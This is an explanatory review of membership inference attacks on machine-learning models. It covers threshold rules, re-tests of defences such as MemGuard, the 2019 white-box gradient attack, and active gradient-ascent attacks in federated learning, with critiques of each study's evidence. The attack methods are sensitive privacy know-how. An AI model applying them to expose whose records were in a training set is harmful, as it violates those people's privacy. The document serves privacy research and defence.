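The larger MNIST networks had a train-test gap below 2 points, so the correctness rule would have done little better than guessing. An attacker can always get an advantage equal to the gap, but a small gap does not guarantee that a model is safe.

### Cut-offs for each class, and defences that seemed to work

Song and Mittal gave each class its own cut-off, just as the 2017 attack gives each class its own classifier. Their first rule is

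member if p_y ≥ τ_y

where τ_y is the cut-off for class y. Their second uses their modified entropy:

M = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ p_i log(1 − p_i), summing over the wrong classes i

member if M ≤ τ′_y

The first term is zero when the true label has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The second grows as any wrong class gains probability. The vector (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) from the toy example has an ordinary entropy of 0.39 whichever class is correct, but its modified entropy is 0.016 if the second class is the true one and 4.9 if the first is.

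The attacker sets the cut-offs by training a shadow model and picking, for each class, the value that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members. This method keeps the shadow model of the 2017 attack but replaces the neural network that classifies the vectors with one cut-off per class.

Song and Mittal used these rules to re-test two defences. The first, *adversarial regularisation*, came from Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr. During training, it pits the target against an attack classifier and penalises the target whenever that classifier succeeds. The second was *MemGuard*, by Jia and colleagues. It leaves the model alone and adds noise to each prediction vector, chosen so that an attack classifier becomes undecided while the predicted label stays the same. For both defences, the original researchers had reported attack accuracies close to 50%:

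| Defence and data | Reported attack accuracy | Best rule in the re-test | Correctness rule alone | Best attack with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation, Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 67.6% |
| Adversarial regularisation, Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% | 55.1% | 67.8% |
| MemGuard, location check-ins | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 81.1% |
| MemGuard, Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 79.4% |

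The correctness rule alone accounts for the whole result in the last row. The hospital model was right on 99.95% of its training records and 51.8% of the others. MemGuard never changes a predicted label, so it could not have reduced the rule's accuracy below about 74%, which follows from those two accuracies. MemGuard's noise helped against attacks that use the probabilities, but it lowered the best attack's accuracy by only about 5 points.

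The defences had looked stronger because their designers tested them only with neural-network attack classifiers, which the defences were built to confuse. Four of the six attacks in the MemGuard evaluation did not account for the defence. Song and Mittal recommend that the attacker always adapt to the defence by training shadow models with it and setting the cut-offs on those models.

They also compared adversarial regularisation with *early stopping*, which means ending training sooner. When they stopped an undefended purchase model at about the same test accuracy as the defended one, the best attack reached 59.2%, against 59.5% with the defence. Later work with a far stronger attack also supports early stopping. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack on one image classifier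 at several points in its training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 18.3% of members at the end of training and 0.16% at an earlier point, when training accuracy was 86%. Stopping at that earlier point would have lowered test accuracy from 76.8% to 68.3%.

### Re-running the learned classifier

Song and Mittal tested cut-offs and neural-network attack classifiers on the same undefended models. The cut-offs were more accurate on the CIFAR-100 model (73.7% against 67.7%) and on both Texas100 models (67.8% against 63.0%, and 79.4% against 74.0%). The classifiers were more accurate on the location model (81.1% against 78.1%) and, very slightly, on Purchase100. The cut-offs also came close to the accuracy of the 2019 white-box attack on most of its targets.

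Other researchers have re-run the 2017 attack. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) tested a version with five shadow models on two-layer neural networks. On Purchase-100X, a larger purchase dataset built in the same way as the original, the attack had a precision of 67% and a balanced accuracy of 75%. The rule of Yeom and colleagues, which uses the average training loss as its cut-off, had a balanced accuracy of only 67%, but a loss cut-off tuned on separate data reached 81%. So whether a simple rule beats the 2017 attack can depend on how its cut-off is set.

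The same experiments also measured the highest precision that each attack could reach if the attacker was free to choose the cut-off:

| Data | Learned classifier | One loss cut-off | One loss cut-off per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100X | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Texas100 | 89% | 76% | 92% |
| RCV1X (news articles in 52 topics) | 92% | 58% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 73% | 81% |

With a single cut-off, the loss rule does much worse than the learned classifier on the hospital records and the news articles. With one cut-off per class, it matches or beats the classifier on all four datasets, which suggests that much of the classifier's benefit on the hospital and news data came from judging each class separately. These results are for a cautious attacker, who may flag very few records. On the news articles, the learned classifier's membership advantage at its most precise setting was only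 0.6 percentage points.

Two benchmarks of many attacks found a similar pattern. *SoK* used public code for 15 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 attack had a membership advantage of 34.5%, slightly more than the correctness rule's 32.8%. On CIFAR-100, the rule did better, with 70.6% against the attack's 58.5%. The attack classifier has the prediction vector and the true class, which are all it needs to apply the rule. Since it did 12 points worse on CIFAR-100, its training must have failed to find a pattern that one line of code can express.

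He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Membership-Doctor*, tested nine attacks on image classifiers of four architectures. The most accurate attack was a neural network that received the prediction vector and whether the predicted label was correct. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 82.5% accuracy, against 65.3% for the correctness rule. The rule's figure matches the formula for models with 100% training accuracy and 69.3% test accuracy. But on scene photographs in 40 classes, the best neural-network attack reached 96.8% and a per-class cut-off on the true label's probability reached 96.5%. He and colleagues recommend the cut-offs to attackers with little computing power.

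The re-runs never came close to the 2017 result on purchase data. Nobody can repeat the attack on Google's model, because the service has closed, but four tests on purchase models show how the attack's success varied with the target:

| Target | Test accuracy | Balanced accuracy of the correctness rule | Balanced accuracy of the learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google model of Shokri and colleagues | 66% | 67% | 96% |
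| Local network of Shokri and colleagues | 66% | 66% | 92% |
| Network in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* | 71% | 65% | 75% |
| Undefended network re-tested by Song and Mittal | 81% | 60% | 68% |

The 96% is calculated from the precision and recall that Shokri and colleagues reported. The targets differ in architecture, and the last one had about twice as much training data, so the table doesn't let us determine what caused the decline. The headline result came from a model that was wrong about a third of the time on new shoppers. On the most accurate of the four models, the learned classifier was only 8 points better than the correctness rule. Rahmani and colleagues consider the purchase and hospital datasets too simple in structure for studying privacy.

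The evidence suggests that attackers have little reason to train an attack classifier. A cut-off on the true label's probability, set separately for each class, usually comes within a few points of the classifier and sometimes beats it. A classifier can help in cases like the hospital model that revealed only labels, where it could learn which wrong answers were typical of members. Shadow models are still useful because most of the simpler rules use at least one to set their cut-offs.

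Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on models that generalise well, using 256 shadow models. When the attacker could tolerate very few false alarms, the 2017 attack did not do significantly better than a plain loss cut-off, despite needing much more computation.

A learned classifier also adds randomness. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues built the 2017 attack three times from the same shadow data, changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 10% on a CIFAR-10 model, each of the three versions flagged many members that the other two missed.

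## How does the white-box attack of 2019 use a model's internals?

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018, presented at a conference in 2019) examines what an attacker gains from having a model's parameters. Its attack is built around the gradient of the loss, which training uses to update those parameters. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr had first extended the 2017 attack by giving its classifier the activations of every hidden layer as well as the prediction vector, but this did no better than the prediction vector alone.

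### Why a small gradient hints at membership

*Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, takes small steps against the gradients of the loss on randomly chosen batches of records. Once the model fits a record well, the gradient of the loss on that record is close to zero. Training reduces both the loss and its gradient directly for members, but for non-members only as far as the learned patterns also apply to them.

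A white-box attacker can compute the gradient for any record whose label is known. The attacker runs the record through the model, calculates the loss and works backwards through the layers, as the developer does in training, but leaves the parameters unchanged. A common summary is the *gradient norm*, the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries.

The calculation is short for a model with one layer. The model gives class k the score z_k = Σ W_kj x_j, where x_j is feature j of the record and W_kj is a weight. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_i). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the effect of each score on the cross-entropy loss, which is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Multiplying by the input gives the gradient for each weight:

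∂L/∂W_kj = (p_k − y_k) x_j

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes the gradient as prediction minus label, multiplied by the input feature. The gradient norm is therefore the length of the error vector p − y times the length of the input x.

Suppose that such a model sorts shoppers into styles A, B and C according to which of three products they bought, with these invented weights:

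| Style | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Two shoppers both belong to style A. The model fits one of them well and the other poorly:

| | Well-fitted shopper | Poorly fitted shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases x | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Scores for A, B, C | (3, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Probabilities p | (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | (0.422, 0.422, 0.155) |
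| Loss | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Error p − y | (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017) | (−0.578, 0.422, 0.155) |
| Gradient for the style A weights | (−0.064, −0.064, 0) | (−0.578, 0, −0.578) |
| Gradient for the style B weights | (0.047, 0.047, 0) | (0.422, 0, 0.422) |
| Gradient for the style C weights | (0.017, 0.017, 0) | (0.155, 0, 0.155) |
| Gradient norm | 0.11 | 1.04 |

The second gradient norm is nine times the first. Suppose the developer takes one training step on the poorly fitted shopper's record, with a learning rate of 1. The probability of style A for that shopper rises from 0.42 to 0.82, and the gradient norm falls from 1.04 to 0.32. The other shopper's gradient norm also falls, from 0.11 to 0.05, even though that record was not used in the step. Both shoppers are of style A and both bought product 1, so a correction for one helps the other. The attack works only if training reduces gradient norms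 more for members than for non-members, who also benefit from this shared improvement.

In a one-layer model, an attacker who knows x, y and p can calculate the gradient without seeing the weights, so access to the gradient adds no information. The gradients of a deep network's hidden layers, however, depend on activations and weights that only a white-box attacker has.

Nasr and colleagues argue that these gradients can reveal membership even when the model's predictions are about as good on new data as on training data. A deep network may have millions of parameters and far fewer training records, so they reason that its gradient is unlikely to follow the same distribution on members and non-members. This is plausible but not a proof, and they gloss over one step. Training pushes the *average* gradient over the training set towards zero, but individual gradients can cancel out. For example,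 if two members bought the same products but belong to different styles, the best a model can do is give each style a probability of one half. The two gradients are then equal and opposite, and neither is zero. All the members' gradients approach zero only when the model can fit every record, as large networks often can.

### Evidence from gradient norms

Nasr and colleagues tracked the last layer's gradient norms while a network trained on Purchase100, and found that the norms fell for members but not for non-members. They also compared the image classifiers DenseNet and ResNet, using public versions that others had trained on CIFAR-100. The two models had similar train-test gaps, but the norms of members and non-members overlapped less for DenseNet, and the full attack was more accurate on it. Within a single model, the attack also did better on classes where the norms of members and non-members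 differed more.

In later tests, the norm alone was less useful to an attacker who needs to be sure. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *ImpMIA* because they considered it the main signal in the 2019 attack. They could not test that attack itself because its code was unavailable. The norm had an AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01% it found only about 0.1% of members. Most of their non-members came from other image collections, which may have raised the AUC.

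They also tried the gradient of the *margin*, the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score. Its norm did worse than the ordinary gradient norm, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.81. In a one-layer model, the margin's gradient norm depends only on the length of x, not on how well the model fits the record. The drop suggests that much of the signal in the ordinary norm comes from the size of the prediction error, which a black-box attacker can also see. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), which also tested gradient norms, concluded that ordinary deep models often behave so similarly on training and test records that it is difficult to infer every member accurately.

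In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They attached small sets of extra parameters to five older open-weight models, including LLaMA-7B, and computed the gradients for those parameters. They summarised each gradient matrix in eight numbers that describe its size, where its largest entries lie and how concentrated it is. A small classifier trained on labelled members and non-members had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.99 on four text collections. Texts that a model had trained on tended to give smaller and more concentrated gradients.

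At least one of those collections looks unreliable as a test. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, the simplest score, based on how well the model predicts the text, had an AUC as low as 0.22. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the model predicted the non-members better than the members, so the two groups of books must differ in some way besides whether the model was trained on them. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that difference too.

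### The attack network

For each record, the 2019 attacker collects five kinds of feature. A forward pass through the target model gives the activations of every hidden layer, the prediction vector and the loss. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's parameters. The fifth is the true label, encoded as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

A separate component of the attack network processes each feature. Nasr and colleagues expected some layers to reveal more about membership than others, and they wanted the network to learn how to treat each layer before combining them.

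| Feature | Access needed | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction vector | black-box | fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units |
| True label | none | fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units |
| Loss | black-box, with the true label | fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units |
| Activations, layer by layer | white-box | fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units |
| Gradients, layer by layer | white-box | convolutional layer with 1,000 kernels, then fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units |

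Each unit of a *fully connected* layer takes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at many positions. The gradient of a fully connected layer is a grid in which each row holds the gradients of the weights that feed one unit. Nasr and colleagues applied kernels as long as a row to this grid, so that each kernel can pick up patterns among the gradients of a single unit.

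An *encoder* then joins the outputs of all the components and passes them through layers of 256, 128, 64 and 1 units. The last unit's output is the attack's score for the record. If the attacker has snapshots of the target from several stages of training, the same network can take the features from all of them together.

The attack network's gradient components are large. The last layer of the Purchase100 target has 128 inputs and 100 outputs. The 1,000 kernels produce 100,000 numbers from its gradient, and connecting these to a layer of 128 units takes 12.8 million weights. The attack network for this target trained on 20,000 records, so it had ample capacity to memorise them.

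### Training on known members

The most direct way to train the attack network is to use the target itself. The attacker already knows some of the target's members, along with some non-members from the same population, and computes the five features for each. Training then minimises

Σ over known members (h(d) − 1)² + Σ over known non-members h(d)²

where h(d) is the attack network's score for record d. A member with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to this loss, and a non-member with the same score adds 0.81. Squaring the errors makes the score behave like a probability. Suppose the network cannot tell a certain group of records apart, and 70% of them are members. The score that minimises 0.7(h − 1)² + 0.3h² is exactly 0.7. With absolute errors, the best score for the whole group would be 1.

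Each training batch contained equal numbers of members and non-members so that the network would not favour the larger group. The attacker then applies the network to records whose membership is unknown. In the main experiments, the attacker started with half of the target's training set.

### Which layers reveal the most

Nasr and colleagues used this version of the attack to compare the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They took a publicly available copy trained on CIFAR-100. In each test, the attack network received only some of the features:

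| Features | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of the last layer (the prediction vector) | 74.6% |
| Output of the second-to-last layer | 74.1% |
| Output of the third-to-last layer | 72.9% |
| Outputs of the last three layers | 74.6% |
| Gradient of the last layer | 75.1% |
| Gradient of the second-to-last layer | 74.6% |
| Gradient of the third-to-last layer | 73.5% |
| Gradient of the fourth-to-last layer | 72.6% |
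| Gradients of the last four layers | 75.15% |
| Gradients and outputs of all layers | 75.18% |

The attack is most accurate on the last layer and steadily less accurate on earlier ones, whether it uses outputs or gradients. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers extract simple features, which are much the same for members and non-members, while the last layers connect abstract features to classes and depend most on the particular training set. Combining layers adds little accuracy, because the last layer already contains most of the membership information found in the earlier ones.

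The one-layer formula explains why the last layer's gradient adds so little here. In any softmax network, that gradient is (p_k − y_k) h_j, where h is the output of the layer before. Of these terms, a black-box attacker lacks only h, and the attack on h alone reached 74.1%.

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. The test used 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing every attack on the same records makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but a gap of a few hundredths of a point is still noise.

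AlexNet was also an odd target. It was right on 99% of its training images and 44% of the others, so the correctness rule would have had a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, higher than any figure in the table. Like the 2017 classifier in the *SoK* tests on CIFAR-100, the full attack network failed to learn that rule even though its inputs contained the necessary information. The table may therefore understate how much each layer reveals. On better-generalising targets such as DenseNet, the gradients added several points.

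### Why shadow models fit internal features badly

An attacker who knows no members can use shadow models, as in the 2017 attack. The attacker trains a shadow model with the target's architecture, computes the five features for that model's members and non-members, and trains the attack network on them. This approach is harder to apply to hidden layers than to outputs.

The outputs of two models correspond, because the first output of each is the probability of the first class, but nothing fixes the order of the units in a hidden layer. Unit 3 of the target might respond to stripes, while in the shadow model unit 7 does. An attack network that learned to rely on unit 7 of the shadow model would then use the wrong unit of the target. According to Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, this is why the 2019 attack had to learn from the target itself and a large share of its training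 data.

Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, measured the damage on a small CIFAR-10 network. They trained attack classifiers on features from the target itself, or from ten shadow models prepared in different ways. The figures are AUCs:

| Source of the training features | Second-to-last layer's activations | Gradients |
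|---|---|---|
| Target, with known members | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Shadow models with the target's initial parameters | 0.750 | 0.822 |
| Ordinary shadow models | 0.509 | 0.789 |
| Shadow models after re-alignment | 0.813 | 0.834 |

With ordinary shadow models, the attack on activations was no better than guessing, although the layer held plenty of information about membership. The attack on gradients lost much less performance. Cretu and colleagues think this is because members have smaller gradients regardless of how the units are ordered, so an attack classifier can use the overall size of the gradients even if it cannot match units between models.

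The mismatch between the target and its shadow models comes mainly from the random starting values of the parameters. One measure of it is the distance between the first-layer weights of the target and those of a shadow model. Randomly shuffling the target's own units gave a distance of 11.8. A shadow model that differed from the target only in its starting values was at a distance of 12.1, compared with 5.1 when only the training data differed and 3.4 when only the order of the batches did. An attacker is therefore much better placed against a model fine-tuned from a public one, because the starting values are available.

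Re-alignment helps when the units of the shadow and target models are not aligned. The attacker pairs each unit of the shadow model with the most similar unit of the target and reorders the shadow model's units to match, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The most effective method started at the output layer, where the class order is fixed, and worked backward. On VGG16, a larger image classifier, re-alignment raised the activation attack's score from 0.525 to 0.672 but did little for the gradient attack.

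Leino and Fredrikson's attack deals with the problem differently, by keeping the target's layers up to a chosen point and retraining the rest on the attacker's data, so that the internal features stay in place. Differences in how the target and the retrained version use those features are evidence of membership. Cretu and colleagues consider this approach computationally heavy because the attacker must repeat it for every layer and every shadow model.

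### Training without labels

Nasr and colleagues proposed a third way to train the attack network, for an attacker who has some records from the target's training set but doesn't know which ones they are. This method uses the target model itself, so the order of the units isn't a problem.

1. Compute the five kinds of feature on the target for every record.
2. Pass them through the attack network, which reduces each record to one score.
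3. Add a *decoder*, a small network that receives only this score and tries to reconstruct the loss, whether the predicted label was correct, the probability of the true label, the entropy of the prediction vector and the gradient norm.
4. Train the two networks together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, then discard the decoder.
5. Compute the scores of the records under attack and sort them into two groups with a clustering algorithm.
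6. Call the group with the smaller average gradient norm the members.

This arrangement is a kind of *autoencoder*, a network that is trained to compress its input and then restore it. The restored quantities all depend on how well the target fits the record, so a single score has to summarize that fit. Since each record has only one score, the clustering amounts to choosing a cut-off.

The attacker must judge many records at once, and the method assumes that the scores fall into two groups, one for members and one for non-members. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, which suits that assumption. If only a few records were members, the algorithm might instead separate easy records from hard ones.

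Nasr and colleagues compared this attack with shadow training on the same white-box features. The last column, calculated from the targets' accuracies, is the balanced accuracy of the correctness rule:

| Target | Without labels | Shadow training | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 64.2% | 59.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
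| Fully connected network, Texas100 | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| Fully connected network, Purchase100 | 71.0% | 68.2% | 60.0% |

The attack without labels beat shadow training in every comparison, by between 1 point (Texas100) and 7 points (DenseNet). It trailed the attack that used known members by 0.1 to 3.1 points. On Texas100, neither the attack without labels nor shadow training did much better than the correctness rule.

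The comparison probably understates what shadow training can do. Nasr and colleagues trained only one shadow model for each of the Texas100 and Purchase100 targets. Their study also came before the re-alignment work, so the attack network had to handle mismatched units. On CIFAR-100, the shadow and target models each trained on 50,000 of the same 60,000 images, so they shared at least 40,000. This overlap should help the attacker, but shadow training still did worse.

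### Choosing the best of 100 versions

Nasr and colleagues trained each attack network for 100 passes over its data and kept the version with the highest test accuracy. They list training and test records for the attack, but no third set for choosing the version. The reported accuracy is therefore the best of 100 results on the test records, and the chosen version may have scored highest partly by chance.

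Two recent studies deal with the same problem elsewhere in machine learning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the effect by choosing a version on one half of the test items and scoring it on both halves. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised the AUC by about 0.04 compared with choosing one at random. The configurations included quite different kinds of model, so some of that gain was probably real.

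A rough calculation suggests a smaller effect in the 2019 experiments. If all 100 versions were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the best would score about 2.5 standard errors too high, or 1.1 points on the CIFAR-100 tests. Successive versions of one network make many of the same mistakes, so the true bias is probably smaller. A 1.1-point bias could not produce the 7-point lead on DenseNet, but it is as large as the lead on Texas100 and larger than most of the differences between AlexNet's layers.

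The choice is harder to justify for the attack without membership labels. If Nasr and colleagues picked its best version in the same way, they used labels that such an attacker doesn't have. An attacker with known members can avoid the problem by setting some aside, as Cretu and colleagues did when they reserved 2,000 records to choose among versions of their attack classifier.

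## What does an attacker gain by watching or joining the training?

The attacks described so far examine one finished model. In the second half of their 2019 paper, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker several versions of the same model and, in some tests, let the attacker take part in training it. They kept the same attack network.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers often *fine-tune* a trained model, meaning they continue training it on new records. Nasr and colleagues trained models on 60% of the training data and fine-tuned them on the other 40%. The attacker had both versions of each model and tried to distinguish the original records, the added records, and non-members. The last column, calculated from the fine-tuned model's accuracies, shows how well the correctness rule would separate members from non-members.

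| Target | Original from added | Original from non-members | Added from non-members | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 75.4% | 71.3% | 80% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 63.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 68% |
| Texas100 | 58.4% | 68.4% | 67.2% | 73% |
| Purchase100 | 64.4% | 73.8% | 71.2% | 61% |

The attacker could tell original records from added ones with an accuracy of 58% to 64%. This is lower than one would expect, because the first model never saw the added records, so telling the two groups apart amounts to ordinary membership inference against that model. The attack network was 68% to 75% accurate against finished models trained on the same datasets. It may have done worse here because it relied too much on the second model, which was trained on both groups.

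Attackers can now often compare a model before and after training, because many developers fine-tune a language model that anyone can download. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen attacks on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Five of the attacks used the original model as a reference. A text that only the fine-tuned model predicts well was probably in the fine-tuning data, while a text that both models predict well is probably easy to predict. Using the original model revealed more about which texts were used in training, and the attacks reached an AUC of 0.775 even with conservative training settings.

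### Watching a shared model train

In *federated learning*, several participants train one shared model without pooling their records. In each round, every participant downloads the shared parameters, trains on its own data and uploads the result. A central server then averages the uploads to produce the next shared model.

A passive server follows these rules but studies each participant's upload. It can therefore ask whether a record belongs to one particular participant. A passive participant sees only the average. It can subtract its own upload, which leaves the average of the others:

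average of the others = (N × shared parameters − own parameters) / (N − 1)

With two participants, this gives the other one's parameters exactly. With more, the attacker can learn only that somebody else trained on the record.

Nasr and colleagues used four participants, each of which made one pass over its data per round. The researchers' graphics cards limited the attack network to examining five rounds, which for CIFAR-100 were rounds 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. The attacker again knew half of the target's training records.

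Several snapshots of a model can reveal more than a single snapshot because they show how a record's loss changes during training. An easy non-member and a well-learned member may end with the same low loss, but the member's loss has usually fallen further. Later snapshots were also more useful against AlexNet, where the passive server was 57.4% accurate with snapshots from rounds 5 to 25 and 85.1% accurate with those from rounds 100 to 300. Nasr and colleagues explain that a model first learns general features and only later fits unusual records. Both tests used five snapshots, so they don't show how much each additional snapshot helps.

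Averaging makes the attack harder. If training on a record moves one parameter of its holder's model by 0.04, averaging that model with three others reduces the record's effect to 0.01, and the holder starts the next round from the average. Averaging preserves patterns common to all the participants' data, because every upload moves the parameters in the same direction.

### Interfering with the training

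An active attacker can raise the loss on a target record x on purpose. It moves the parameters along the gradient instead of against it:

W ← W + γ ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on x and γ sets the step size. The attacker puts the altered parameters back into the shared training and watches the loss on x. If a participant holds x, that participant's training brings the large loss back down. If nobody holds x, the loss falls only as far as training on similar records reduces it.

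In the one-layer example, the model gave the poorly fitted shopper's correct style a probability of 0.42. One step of this *gradient ascent* with γ = 1 lowers this to 0.10. One ordinary training step on the shopper's record, with a learning rate of 1, then raises it to 0.68. In federated learning, averaging makes both changes smaller, but the attacker can repeat its step in every round. On Purchase100, Nasr and colleagues found that the gradient norms of attacked members stayed close to those of other members, while the norms of attacked non-members kept growing.

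A server can also isolate one participant by withholding the average and letting that participant continue from its own parameters. The model then fits that participant's data more closely because nobody else's updates dilute it. These are the accuracies of all the attackers:

| Attacker | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Texas100 | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive server | 85.1% | 79.2% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
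| Server using gradient ascent | 88.2% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 75.4% |
| Isolating server | 89.0% | 84.3% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| Isolating server using gradient ascent | 92.1% | 87.3% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Passive participant | 73.1% | 72.2% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Participant using gradient ascent | 76.3% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 69.8% |

Comparing the isolating server's attack with an attack on a single finished model gives a rough estimate of how much the snapshots help. Without averaging, the server's target resembles a model that one developer trained alone, except that the attacker sees five versions of it. On CIFAR-100, the attack on a single finished DenseNet was 74.3% accurate, 10 points below the isolating server's. The difference was 1 to 2 points on Texas100 and Purchase100. The CIFAR-100 models also differed in how much data they trained on, so the snapshots may not account for the whole 10 points.

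### How far the 2019 results reach

Four participants is a small number, and the passive participant's attack became much less accurate as the number grew. Against AlexNet, its accuracy was 89.0% with two participants, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. The paper's main results give 73.1% for the same attack with four participants, so individual figures may be off by a few points.

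The participants in the CIFAR-100 tests also shared images. Each trained on 30,000 of the 50,000 training images, so each image belonged to more than two participants on average. Averaging dilutes a shared image's influence less, which probably helped the passive participant.

The gains from gradient ascent are the least certain. Nasr and colleagues measured them on 100 members and 100 non-members, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. Most of the gains were 3 or 4 points. All were positive, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But if they also used these 200 records to pick the best of 100 versions of the attack network, that choice could have produced gains of this size.

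A later test found larger gains. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, compared gradient ascent by a malicious participant with a passive attack that counts correctly classified records as members. On Texas100, the passive attack was 64% accurate and gradient ascent 83%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 58% and 73%, but the gain shrank to 4 points when the participants held different mixes of classes. Accuracy also fell as the number of records targeted at once rose from 100 to 500, and as the number of participants rose from 8 to 30, since a single attacker has less influence on the average in a larger group.

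These accuracies are also optimistic because Mo and colleagues report each attack's best round, and a real attacker would not know which round that was.

Active attackers also risk being detected through the changes they make to the model. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) models an attacker who takes five gradient-ascent steps. These steps alter the model, so an audit can detect a change in its checksum, a short fingerprint of the model's contents. A passive attacker who only compares gradients leaves the model unchanged, so the audit can detect only the extra time the comparison takes.

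*Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes a more capable dishonest server, which builds parameters to test for one record and plants them in the shared model.

### More participants and fewer false alarms

None of the accuracies above show whether an attacker can identify members while raising very few false alarms. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, tested this for a passive server with ten participants over 300 rounds. Their attack needs no shadow models and no known members, because it uses the other participants' uploads to learn what a non-member looks like:

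1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the record, using the current shared model.
2. Measure how closely each participant's upload points in the same direction as this gradient. The measure, *cosine similarity*, is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Fit a bell curve to the other participants' similarities, leaving out extremely high values, since those participants may hold the record too. Find the share of the curve that lies below the target participant's value.
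4. Average this share over all rounds, and call the record a member if the result is high.

The results on CIFAR-100 show how much each part of the attack contributes. The figures are the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would find 0.1%:

| Signal | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.14% | 0.26% |
| Cosine similarity in one round | 7.3% | 5.5% |
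| Cosine similarity averaged over rounds | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| Full attack, with the other participants as a reference | 67.0% | 68.7% |

This supports the 2019 claim about repeated snapshots much more directly than the original experiments. The same measurement found 7 to 8 times as many members when the server combined all the rounds. The gradient norm alone, which had looked promising in 2019, found almost no members. The attack also worked on photographs of skin diseases, which are closer to the hospital example than CIFAR images are. It found 62% of members with AlexNet and 32% with ResNet18.

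Adding participants strengthened this server's attack but weakened the 2019 attack by a passive participant. The server sees every upload separately, so each additional participant gives it another example of a model that probably did not train on the record. The passive participant sees only one average, in which each additional participant dilutes the contributions of the others.

The server's attack also worked better when participants held very different mixes of classes, finding 98% of members on AlexNet. Zhu and colleagues caution that this is partly because the task becomes easier. If a participant has images of only one class, the label alone is a strong clue to membership. Most of the non-members in their tests were other participants' training images, so a guess based on labels could succeed without any leak from the model.

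*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the attack with the same dataset, architecture and number of participants (ten). The attack found 12.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 68.7% in the original paper. The re-test trained for 100 rounds instead of 300, which probably explains part of the difference, since the original attack grew much stronger during the first 200 rounds. When the data was made uneven, the attack found 76%. Even 12.4% is over 100 times what guessing would achieve, but the shared model was a fairly easy target because it was right on only 46% of unseen images.

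### Hiding the individual uploads

The server's advantage depends on seeing each participant's upload. *Secure aggregation* is a family of cryptographic methods that let the server compute the average without seeing any individual upload. Zhu and colleagues say it blocks their attack, although its overhead makes it hard to use in practice.

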